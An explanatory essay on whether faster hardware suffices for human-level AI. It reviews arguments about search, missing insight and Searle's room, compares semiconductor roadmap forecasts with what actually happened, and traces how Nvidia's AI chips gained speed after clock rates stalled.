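But the size of a search is a poor measure of ability. Moravec attributed forty years of progress in computer chess to a handful of good ideas and, especially, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. That increase adds only four or five half-moves to the depth of a full search, or about nine with ideal pruning, yet it helped take chess programs from atrocious play to victory over the world champion.

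Kurzweil used chess to argue that hardware and software improve together. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal, he gave Carnegie Mellon's 1988 chess computer a rating of 2,400, against 2,800 for a human, and credited Deep Blue with both more computing power and better pattern recognition. The claim about pattern recognition is hard to reconcile with Moravec's account, because he says Deep Blue's designers did not build it to see patterns.

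#### The 3-SAT result of October 2026

A better algorithm can change how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger, which a faster chip cannot do. One illustration is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables meets a list of conditions, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard have depended on this hypothesis.

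The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, which is what "o(n)" means. OpenAI published a similar result at the same time. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time as a modest factor multiplied by

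2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2 and any hidden constant set to 1, it is still about two thirds when n is 2^100.

OpenAI's algorithm has no practical value for now. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm still checks every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the method will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique used in practical 3-SAT programs. When such a program reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of its choices caused it and adds a rule against repeating them. This often works very well, although some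 inputs are still too hard for it.

The new method also doesn't speed up other searches. The best algorithms for finding a travelling salesman's shortest route still take roughly 2^n time for n cities. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. With three billion users, there are more than 10^2,200 groups of that size, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

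#### What the search argument leaves out

People can't reliably find that group of 300 friends either. A human-level machine only has to match people, who get by without solving the worst cases of such problems. Exponential growth is therefore an argument only against designs that depend on solving those cases, and it applies to them however fast the hardware is.

In 2006 it was reasonable to think that computers lacked whatever lets people avoid an exponential search. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, pointed out that theorem-proving programs ran into an "exponential explosion", while human mathematicians avoided it and proved far more complex theorems. Engineers who wanted a formal proof that a chip was correct had to choose the intermediate steps themselves and let the program fill in the rest. That contrast has largely disappeared. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that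 AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In November 2026 he admitted in Computational Complexity that he had failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years.

According to Anthropic, an internal research model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Blind search couldn't have done this, because even a single page has more possible texts than any computer could check. The model must have learned which steps were worth trying. That training took a great deal of computation, so hardware helped make the full search unnecessary, even though it could never have carried it out.

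### Missing understanding

A common objection to hardware forecasts is that nobody can build an intelligent machine without some insight into how intelligence works, and charts of computing prices don't measure that insight. On this view, even if we knew when computers would become fast enough, we would know little about when they would become intelligent.

Yudkowsky blamed AI's reputation for broken promises on how easily people believe they know more about AI than they do. Building a star from hydrogen is difficult too, he wrote, but astronomers don't have a terrible reputation for promising to do it and failing. Some early researchers expected a layered network trained by backpropagation to be "intelligent", which he compared to alchemy. He also argued that futurists outside the field talk so much about hardware because its progress is easy to measure and progress in understanding intelligence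 is not.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), writing for Yudkowsky's institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, suspected that AI is "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and not one that Moore's law would solve. They reported that most of the field agreed that software was the bottleneck. But they listed hardware that makes computation-hungry algorithms practical, along with enormous datasets, among the advantages that earlier researchers had lacked. They also warned that if the software came late, there might be a glut of computers ready to run many copies of it at high speed.

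The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, gave an example of how extrapolating a trend can mislead. In 2002 a person could send 2 bits per minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 the rate was 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected the interfaces to match speech by 2020. They overlooked the intense concentration each bit demanded from the user, which faster electronics would not reduce. Nordmann also noted that Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it, but no comparable plan existed for understanding the mind.

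Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone was not enough, but thought that researchers were already learning the missing methods from the brain. In his article on Edge, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. With Watts's software as a first stage, a speech recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil considered thirty years a conservative estimate for modelling all the brain's several hundred regions in detail. But he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. By his own figures, productivity would grow 16-fold over 24 years and hardware price-performance 16-million-fold, so writing software by hand would soon be the slower part of the work.

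Moravec replied by pointing to the history of AI research. The computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades, then doubled every year from 1990 to reach 500 MIPS by 1998, and old ideas began to work in reading, speech recognition and translation. A shortage of ideas could also explain the slow decades, so chess provides more useful evidence. Computer makers lent their best machines to chess programmers throughout those decades, for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving while much of AI stood still. The comparison isn't a fair test, since chess suits fast search unusually well, but the difference is hard to explain by a general shortage of insight.

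The argument's weakest premise turned out to be that builders must understand what they build. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. Yudkowsky used that fact to warn that researchers might assemble a working AI from working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole. Moniot, in his MercatorNet review, complained that the learning process in a neural network obscures how the network gets its results. Both described something close to what happened with large language models, whose developers knew how to train them but understood much less about what the finished weights compute. The developers needed insight into learning procedures and network designs, which is a more modest requirement than a theory of intelligence.

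Moniot also held that the missing insights would have to come from people, not machines. The 3-SAT algorithm is a partial counterexample. It is an insight into logic rather than intelligence, but it was well beyond the experts who had studied the problem since 1999.

### Searle's room and the AI@50 poll

The philosopher John Searle argued in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. Questions in Chinese come in through a slot. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters. Readers outside take these for a native speaker's answers, but the person understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also only handles symbols according to rules. On this view, a faster chip would follow the rules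 more quickly but would not produce understanding.

The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person following the rulebook is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Our intuitions about someone shuffling paper may also not tell us anything about a process as large as running a language model. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, needs about 350 billion operations to produce each word or piece of a word, which would take a person about 11,000 years at one operation per second. Searle would say that speed makes no difference to the principle, and universality supports this, since a slow computer can run any program a fast one can, given enough time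 and memory.

This dispute hardly matters, however, for forecasting what machines will be able to do. Searle grants in his example that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a machine could count as human-level by its results even if he still denied that it understood anything. Moravec took the opposite view of minds, that the evidence for one is a machine's performance, "not its makeup". He predicted that the engineers who know advanced robots best will be the last to admit that the robots have minds, and added that a brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope either.

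In surveys, doubts about whether machines can have minds are easily confused with doubts about how well they can perform. In July 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer project there that launched the field. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* describes an informal poll that asked participants when computers would "be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of those who answered, 41% chose "More than 50 years" and another 41% chose "Never".

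These numbers are weaker evidence of expert opinion against the hopeful view than they appear. AI Impacts doesn't know how many people took part. It cites Luke Muehlhauser, who pointed out that many of them were probably college students and that some may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness. The phrase "every aspect" invites that reading, since someone persuaded by Searle could answer "Never" and still expect machines to outperform people at every job. The poll also didn't collect reasons, so the results don't show whether the doubters thought the hardware, the methods or the whole idea was at fault.

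Fifty years after attending the 1956 project, four of the field's founders gave different forecasts at the same conference. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge didn't expect it by then, and Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff believed that really smart machines were not far off.

### Which claims the arguments affect

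The arguments bear differently on the claims that faster hardware is (a) sufficient, (b) the main obstacle, or (c) one necessary input among several.

| Argument | Claim affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | (a) and (c) | Counts against (a) only for programs that give the same answer at any speed. Challenges (c) if a very economical program exists. |
| The dog's mind | (a) | Strong against running a fixed program faster, weak against training a larger one. |
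| Exponential search | (a) | Defeats exhaustive search as a route to human level, but not systems that learn what to skip. |
| Missing understanding | (a) and (b) | Counts against (a) if the known methods fall short, and against (b) if better hardware doesn't help researchers find new ones. Compatible with (c). |
| Searle's room | None, if human-level means results | If it means having a mind, denies that any program is enough, on any hardware. |

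## What engineers expected of transistors in 2006, and what happened

Price forecasts such as Hall's assumed that chipmakers would keep shrinking transistors and that smaller transistors would keep getting faster. By 2006 transistors were still shrinking but had just stopped getting faster. The chip industry had published yearly targets through 2020, so each target can be checked against what happened.

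### Why smaller transistors used to run faster

A transistor in a processor has a silicon channel between two contacts. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulator. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and lets current flow. Without that voltage, the current stops or nearly stops. The gate length is the distance electrons travel under the gate.

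In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor by dividing its voltage and all its lengths, including the insulator's thickness, by the same factor s.

- Capacitance, the charge the gate holds per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. It changes by (1/s²) ÷ (1/s) = 1/s.
- Current is proportional to the channel's width, the capacitance per unit area and the voltage. It changes by (1/s) × s × (1/s) = 1/s.
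- Switching time is capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it also changes by 1/s. The clock can tick s times as often.
- Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, which changes by (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s².

The same area now holds s² times as many transistors, each using 1/s² as much power, so the heat per unit area stays the same. Chipmakers typically shrank lengths by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so under Dennard's rule each generation had twice as many transistors in the same area, running 40% faster, with no increase in heat.

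If the voltage stays fixed, the current no longer falls, and the transistor still switches s times as fast. But power per transistor is now multiplied by (1/s) × 1 × s = 1, so it doesn't fall, and there are s² times as many transistors.

| Change when lengths shrink by s | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | s | s | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/s² | 1 | 1/s |
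| Transistors per unit area | s² | s² | s² |
| Heat per unit area | 1 | s² | s |
| Heat per unit area for s = 1.4 | unchanged | doubled | up 40% |

If voltage stays fixed, each new generation of transistors doubles the heat per unit area, so three generations multiply it by eight. Holding the clock speed constant slows this increase but does not stop it.

The industry had never followed Dennard's rule exactly. *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond* (Iwai, 2009) compares the rule with what happened between 1970 and 2000. Gate lengths and insulator thickness fell 100-fold, but supply voltage fell only 10-fold. Clock speeds rose 1,000-fold, when the rule gives a 100-fold rise for that shrink, and power consumption rose 100,000-fold. Early chips used so little power that the industry could tolerate this growth for decades.

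Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, explained that clock frequency had doubled with each generation because transistors became 1.4 times faster and designers cut the number of logic steps between ticks by a factor of 1.4. The number of steps was approaching its lower limit, because a clock pulse needs a minimum number of transistor delays to form properly, and storing results between steps takes up a larger share of the time between ticks as that time shrinks. Clock speeds would therefore have grown more slowly even if heat had been no problem.

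### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold, but some current still flows below it. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut that current tenfold. This minimum depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it. Dennard warned of this in a 1974 paper.

To lower the supply voltage without slowing the transistor, engineers also have to lower the threshold voltage, which increases the current that leaks through the transistor when it is switched off. In Iwai's example, leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold, so lowering it from 300 to 100 millivolts raises leakage about 2,000-fold. This adds up because a chip has hundreds of millions or billions of transistors.

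The insulator also leaked, because by 2003 it was only about 1.2 nanometres thick, or three to four layers of atoms, and electrons could tunnel through it. A thinner insulator would have leaked far more, but a thicker one would have weakened the gate's control over the channel.

### The industry's roadmap

Chipmakers, equipment suppliers and researchers coordinated their plans through the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which they revised every two years. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds of 5.2 GHz in 2005, 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016, when gates would be 9 nanometres long and processors would run at 0.4 volts. Kahng's tables also show the threshold voltage falling to 0.003 volts and leakage per unit of transistor width rising 1,000-fold. These figures were cautious, since the 2001 edition no longer projected that clock speeds would double with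 every generation.

The next editions were more ambitious. The 2003 edition forecast a clock speed of 9.3 GHz for 2007, according to slides from NIST, the US standards agency. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (ITRS, 2005), to which 1,288 experts contributed, kept that figure and forecast 73.1 GHz for 2020, when gates would be 6 nanometres long. In *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who helped to oversee the roadmap, called the proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures. The 2006 update left the sizes for 2020 unchanged, according to Ishiuchi's *ITRS 2006 Updateの概要* (2007), a summary by the chair of Japan's roadmap committee.

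The fastest personal computer processor on sale in 2005 ran at 3.8 GHz, so the clock forecast was wrong in its first year. It came from a calculation of how quickly single transistors could switch, with 12 such delays to a tick. Heat limits appeared elsewhere in the document, and the two don't fit together. Between 2005 and 2020 the roadmap had 32 times as many transistors per unit area and a clock 14 times as fast, while the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.7 and the gate length from 32 to 6 nanometres. If capacitance shrinks with gate length, as in Dennard's rule, heat per unit area would change by

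32 × 14 × (0.7/1.1)² × (6/32) ≈ 34.

The roadmap allowed it to rise by less than 20%. A chip could have met both targets only if a far smaller share of its transistors switched in each clock cycle.

ITRS described its figures more as a guide to where research should focus than as forecasts. It coloured a target red if nobody knew how to meet it in manufacturing. Engineers called a column of red cells the "red brick wall" and feared that transistors would stop shrinking there. The 1999 edition put the wall as early as 2005, and the 2001 edition moved it to 2003. ITRS warned that treating red numbers as certain would be "a serious mistake". It explained that some would probably be met late, and others might never be met, because progress ended or a workaround made the target irrelevant. Kahng defined a red brick more practically, as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

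### The Lincoln Laboratory review

In *New Process Technologies* (September 2006), Keast, Chen and three other engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, asked whether ordinary silicon transistors would last to the end of the roadmap. They thought chipmakers could probably print the smaller patterns. Their own laboratory had made a 9-nanometre gate in 2001. They were less sure that such small transistors would work well enough to be worth making, and they examined the benefits one at a time.

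Cost per transistor had fallen from about $12 in the first chips to a ten-thousandth of a cent. But a leading factory cost about $4 billion, and a set of the masks that carry a chip's pattern cost more than $1 million, so the newest process made financial sense only for products sold in large volumes. Power was a bigger worry. Lowering the supply voltage from 5 volts to 1 had by itself cut power 25-fold, but the projections showed only one more halving over the next 15 years. The wiring in one IBM processor used more than half of the switching power.

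By 2006, processor clock speeds had stalled for the first time in 35 years, and no processor had passed 4 GHz. Keast and colleagues blamed the gate insulator, whose thickness had been stuck at 1.2 nanometres since 2003. They saw three possible futures for silicon. Clock speeds might have peaked, leaving only gains in cost and density. A better insulator might let speeds climb again, perhaps in ten years. Or new transistor shapes might let speeds rise, but more slowly than before.

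They also considered replacements for silicon, including germanium, carbon nanotubes, thin graphite, molecules and superconducting circuits, and expected none of them to displace it. They concluded that the 2020 roadmap was "theoretically feasible", though Moore's law could hit serious trouble within a few years, partly for economic reasons. Improvements in manufacturing were no longer what made computers faster, and future gains would mostly come from circuits, system architecture and software.

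Most of this was right, but the explanation for stalled clock speeds was incomplete. Intel began selling chips with a better insulator in 2007, but clock speeds didn't start rising again. The roadmap's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, judged in 2020 that the transistors themselves could easily have run circuits at tens of gigahertz. According to Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, engineers could increase either the frequency or the number of transistors without overheating the chip, but not both, and they chose to add transistors.

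### The 2020 forecasts against the outcome

The forecasts below are from the 2005 roadmap. The outcomes are from chips on sale in 2020, mainly Apple's M1 laptop processor and Nvidia's A100, a much larger graphics processor for data centres. A microcent is a millionth of a cent.

| Quantity | Roadmap figure for 2005 | Forecast for 2020 | Outcome in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 5.2 GHz | 73.1 GHz | up to 5.3 GHz |
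| Gate length | 32 nm | 6 nm | roughly 16–20 nm |
| Half the spacing of the tightest wires | 90 nm | 14 nm | 18 nm |
| Transistors on a high-performance processor | 0.55 billion | 17.7 billion | 16 billion (M1), 54 billion (A100) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.25 million | 72 million | 134 million (M1), 66 million (A100) |
| Area of one on-chip memory cell | 0.74 µm² | 0.020 µm² | 0.021 µm² |
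| Supply voltage | 1.1 V | 0.7 V | about 0.75 V, and over 1 V at top speed |
| Cost per transistor | 24.4 microcents | 0.13 microcents | about 0.2 microcents |

The cost outcome is calculated from one estimate by analysts at Georgetown University, who put the price of a wafer of chips made with the M1's process at about $17,000 in 2020.

This is therefore a rough calculation rather than a published figure. At the M1's density, such a wafer holds about 9.5 trillion transistors. If a fifth of them are on defective or incomplete chips, each remaining transistor costs about 0.22 microcents before packaging and testing. By this estimate, the cost per transistor fell about 110-fold in 15 years, short of the roadmap's target of 190-fold.

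The roadmap was nearly right about memory cells and voltage, and too cautious about the density of processors like the M1. It overestimated clock speed by a factor of 14. It forecast 5.2 GHz for 2005, but ordinary desktop processors first reached that speed in about 2020, and only in short bursts. A forecaster who relied on the roadmap in 2006 would have been about right on the supply of transistors but would have badly overestimated how fast a computer could carry out one step after another.

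Density exceeded the forecast, even though both gates and wires stayed larger than planned, because designers made layouts more compact. ITRS had assumed that a logic circuit's layout would hardly improve, so density would rise only as fast as the wires moved closer together. With the wire spacing that chipmakers actually reached, its model gives about 44 million transistors per square millimetre, a third of the M1's density.

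### Limits that gave way and limits that held

The insulator was the first "red brick" problem that engineers solved. They replaced silicon dioxide with a "high-k" material, which gives more capacitance at the same thickness. The constant k is about 3.9 for silicon dioxide and about 20 for hafnium oxide, so a hafnium oxide layer about 6 nanometres thick (1.2 × 20/3.9) gives the same control over the channel as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer. Ishiuchi noted that the 2006 update had postponed this change to 2010 for fast processors, but Intel made it in 2007.

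Short gates also let current leak underneath them, between the transistor's contacts. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate controls it better because it wraps around three of its sides. Iwai expected chipmakers to manage without fins in the 22 nm generation of 2011–12, but Intel's 22 nm processors, which went on sale in 2012, had them.

Printing was harder. Chipmakers project a pattern onto the wafer with light, and the smallest feature they can print is

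W = k₁ × wavelength / (n × sin θ),

where n describes how strongly the material between lens and wafer bends light, θ is the angle of the light cone, and k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. With 193-nanometre light and water under the lens, n × sin θ reaches about 1.35, so the limit for a single exposure is 0.25 × 193/1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres. Chipmakers got past it by printing one layer in several exposures, which is slow and expensive. Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with n × sin θ of only 0.33 and an easier k₁ of 0.35, it prints features of about 14 nanometres. The 2006 update listed it as a leading candidate for the 32 nm generation, due in 2013, but chipmakers didn't use it in volume until about 2019.

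Other limits did not change. New materials and transistor shapes did not alter the 60-millivolt rule, so supply voltages stayed near 0.7 volts and clock speeds stayed below 10 gigahertz. The largest area that a standard machine can print at once is still 858 square millimetres, as in the 2005 roadmap. The roadmap also included a target of moving to 450-millimetre wafers by 2012 to keep costs down, but the industry still uses 300-millimetre ones.

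These cases help to explain why predictions that Moore's law was about to end have such a poor record. The red brick wall of 2003 or 2005 was a limit of particular materials and light sources, and engineers found others. Limits set by temperature and heat have been much harder to overcome, but they stopped only the rise in clock speed, while transistor numbers kept rising. Later predictions put the end further off. Iwai expected leakage to stop gates from shrinking at about 5 nanometres, between 2020 and 2030 according to one passage and in 20 to 30 years according to another. In the 2020 roadmap that Frazzoli describes, printed lines were due to reach their limit at 7 or 8 nanometres around 2030, after which chipmakers would add transistors by stacking them.

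### Why "2 nm" is not a length

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length. The number was once half the spacing between the closest wires, which was also about the gate length. In the 1990s gates became shorter than that, and companies began to use the smaller number or an average of the two. Eventually, according to the 2020 roadmap, each new name was simply 70% of the last one, as in 5, 3 (rounded down from 3.5) and 2.

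By the 45 nm generation, the names no longer matched the chips' dimensions. Iwai's comparison with the roadmap gives that generation a half-spacing of 68 nanometres and a gate length of 32. The roadmap's organisers had stopped using such labels in 2005 because they caused confusion. The most advanced chips of 2020, sold as "5 nm", had wires 36 nanometres apart, so they would have been called 18 nm under the old definition, which was half the distance between wires. In 2 nm chips, the tightest wires are about 20 to 35 nanometres apart and the gates are more than 10 nanometres long. Reading the labels as lengths therefore makes transistors seem much closer to the size of atoms than they are.

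### Transistor manufacture by 2026

The newest transistors replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets of silicon, and the gate surrounds each sheet. Samsung began making them in 2022. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started volume production on its 2 nm process in late 2025, and Intel brought out a comparable process at about the same time. Intel also moved the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room at the front for signal wires.

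Progress continues, but more slowly and at greater expense. Nvidia's A100 had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon in 2020. Its Rubin processor, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion on two pieces, or 168 billion on each. The number per piece has therefore doubled about every three and a half years, slower than Moore's law. Memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking, and were the same size in TSMC's main 3 nm process of 2023 as in its 5 nm process of 2020. A leading factory costs about $20 billion, five times the Lincoln Laboratory's figure. A printing machine cost more than $25 million in 2006, and the most advanced extreme-ultraviolet model now costs well over $300 million.

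TSMC's own figures for its 2 nm process show how far a new generation now falls short of Dennard's rule. The process fits about 15% more transistors in the same area than the 3 nm process. The transistors run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. A 1.4-fold shrink under Dennard's rule would have doubled the number of transistors and made them 40% faster, and at the old speed each would have used about 65% less power.

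## How chips kept improving after clock speeds stalled

AI chips have gained speed much faster than their transistors have improved. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the company's best chips of 2012 and 2022 and found a 1,000-fold rise in peak speed on the arithmetic that neural networks use. Smaller transistors account for part of that rise, and the rest came from designing chips specifically for that arithmetic.

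### Arithmetic that divides easily

In the small network described earlier, a layer of 64 units that receives 64 numbers needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip with 4,096 multiplying circuits could do them all at once. The additions take six rounds, because each unit's 64 products are added in pairs to make 32 sums, then 16, and so on down to a single total. If the network processes 100 examples together, there are 409,600 multiplications to divide among the chip's circuits.

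This operation, called matrix multiplication (a matrix is a table of numbers), makes up most of the work of training and running a network. It also reuses its inputs many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so a chip can fetch each number once and use it 1,000 times.

Many other programs are harder to divide among processors. A chess program that prunes its search must evaluate one move before it can skip the replies to another. A thousand slow processors therefore speed it up much less than one processor a thousand times as fast.

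### From drawing pictures to training networks

Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had many circuits working side by side, because a chip can calculate the colour of each dot in a picture separately. Early GPUs used different circuits for different stages of drawing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with Nvidia's Tesla design of 2006, which replaced those circuits with identical cores that could do a wider range of work. In the same year Nvidia announced CUDA, a set of tools for writing ordinary programs for these cores, and it released CUDA in 2007. Researchers then no longer had to write their calculations as drawing operations.

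Neural-network researchers soon began using GPUs. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a conventional processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, and it won a major contest by a wide margin. Epoch AI lists the GTX 580 at 1.6 trillion operations per second.

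This history supports claim (b), that hardware was the main obstacle. According to a summary of his lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally argued that the algorithms and data had existed since the 1980s and that GPUs supplied what was missing. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that account, which overstates the role of hardware. AlexNet also needed some newer training techniques and more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected in the 1980s.

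### Where the speed came from

The C870, Nvidia's first data-centre GPU, had 128 cores in 2007. The H100, from 2022, has up to 16,896. This increase is the most direct benefit of smaller transistors. The H100's full design has 18,432 cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the spares let Nvidia switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip.

An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. In 2017 Nvidia added a matrix unit, called a Tensor Core, that does 64 such pairs per tick, enough to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. Most of the energy saving is in overhead. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. An ordinary core therefore uses 20 times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic. A matrix instruction needs the same preparation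 but does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic. This gain comes from design, although smaller transistors helped free the room that the units take up.

**Lower precision.** A multiplying circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so an 8-bit multiplier needs roughly a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. Dally's figures for whole numbers are close to that, at a twelfth of the area and a fifteenth of the energy. Wiring and memory shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's GPUs gained 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and by 2024 they could multiply 4-bit numbers with a fractional part. This too is a gain from design, and it depends on networks tolerating the rounding errors.

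**Sparsity.** Developers can often set many of a network's weights to zero without much harm. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip the zeros if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. This doubles the peak speed, but only for networks trimmed to fit the pattern.

**Stacked memory.** High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, with far more connections to it than ordinary graphics memory has. Nvidia adopted it in 2016. One of the first chips to use it could read 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the best figure for the previous design. HBM depends more on advances in memory manufacturing and chip packaging than on smaller transistors in the processor.

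**Several dies in one package.** GPUs had almost reached the largest area that a machine can print at once. In 2024 Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon, called dies, with a link fast enough for programs to treat them as one chip. This advance in packaging doubles the number of transistors, but the buyer also pays for twice as much silicon.

Dally divided the 1,000-fold gain into 16-fold from shorter numbers, 12.5-fold from instructions that do more work at once, 2.5-fold from better transistors and twofold from sparsity. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's article for Nvidia's blog, stresses how little of the gain came from transistors. The published speeds of the two chips suggest that transistors contributed more.

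| Chip and type of arithmetic | Peak speed, trillions of operations per second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012), ordinary cores, 32-bit | 3.9 | |
| H100 (2022), ordinary cores, 32-bit | 67 | 17-fold |
| H100, matrix units, 16-bit | 990 | 15-fold |
| H100, matrix units, 8-bit | 1,980 | twofold |
| H100, the same with half the weights zero | 3,960 | twofold |

Shorter numbers, matrix units and sparsity can't explain the 17-fold gain in the second row, because the calculations in that row use none of them. The H100 has about six times as many cores as the K20X, and they run 2.7 times as fast. It also uses about three times as much power. Dally's figure of 2.5 may cover only the improvement in each transistor, not the increase in their number from 7 billion to 80 billion. These contributions can't be separated entirely, since the matrix units are made of transistors too.

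In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to Nvidia's first two-die AI chip and found a 5,000-fold gain in speed over 12 years. Speed per watt rose 1,250-fold, so the newer chip uses about four times as much power.

### The pace of improvement

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the trend across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They took each chip's peak specifications and fitted a curve of constant growth to each quantity:

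value = a × e^(b × year), with a doubling time of ln 2 / b.

The last column below shows what each rate amounts to over 18 years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 6,100-fold |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 1,700-fold |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.3 years | 44-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (data read per second) | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 39-fold |
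| Launch price | 14.8% | 5 years | 12-fold |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years | 2.2-fold |

The best chip of each year improved slightly faster, by 68.7% a year at 16-bit precision. That is a little slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. But the recent gains came with higher power use and prices. The best chip's power rose from 171 watts to 1,100 over the period, and its price rose 22.7% a year.

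The paper credits 16-bit hardware, matrix units and larger chips with much of the improvement. It doesn't estimate how much transistors contributed, because chip companies keep the necessary design details secret. It does show that designers gave up speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need. The top 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips has fallen since 2022, and its best chip of 2025 is about 63 times slower at this arithmetic than the best chip from its rival AMD.

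Nvidia has claimed faster gains. In 2018 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its GPUs had sped up a scientific simulation 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. The trend became known as Huang's law. In 2024 Nvidia presented a version showing a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, which it calculated by comparing 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in 2024.

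Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this version rests on five chips and mixes levels of precision, and that the number of bits can't keep falling. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the 2024 chip does about 2,200 trillion operations per second, a gain of about 115-fold. Shorter numbers and skipped zeros account for the remaining factor of nine.

The 16-bit and 32-bit trends also mix number formats. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit trend starts from 32-bit speeds. From 2020, the 32-bit trend counts a format called TF32, which Epoch AI lists as 19-bit. The H100 is about seven times as fast in TF32 as in full 32-bit arithmetic. Both trends therefore include jumps that Nvidia can't easily repeat, and a smooth curve fitted through them overstates the steady rate of improvement.

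### What a dollar buys

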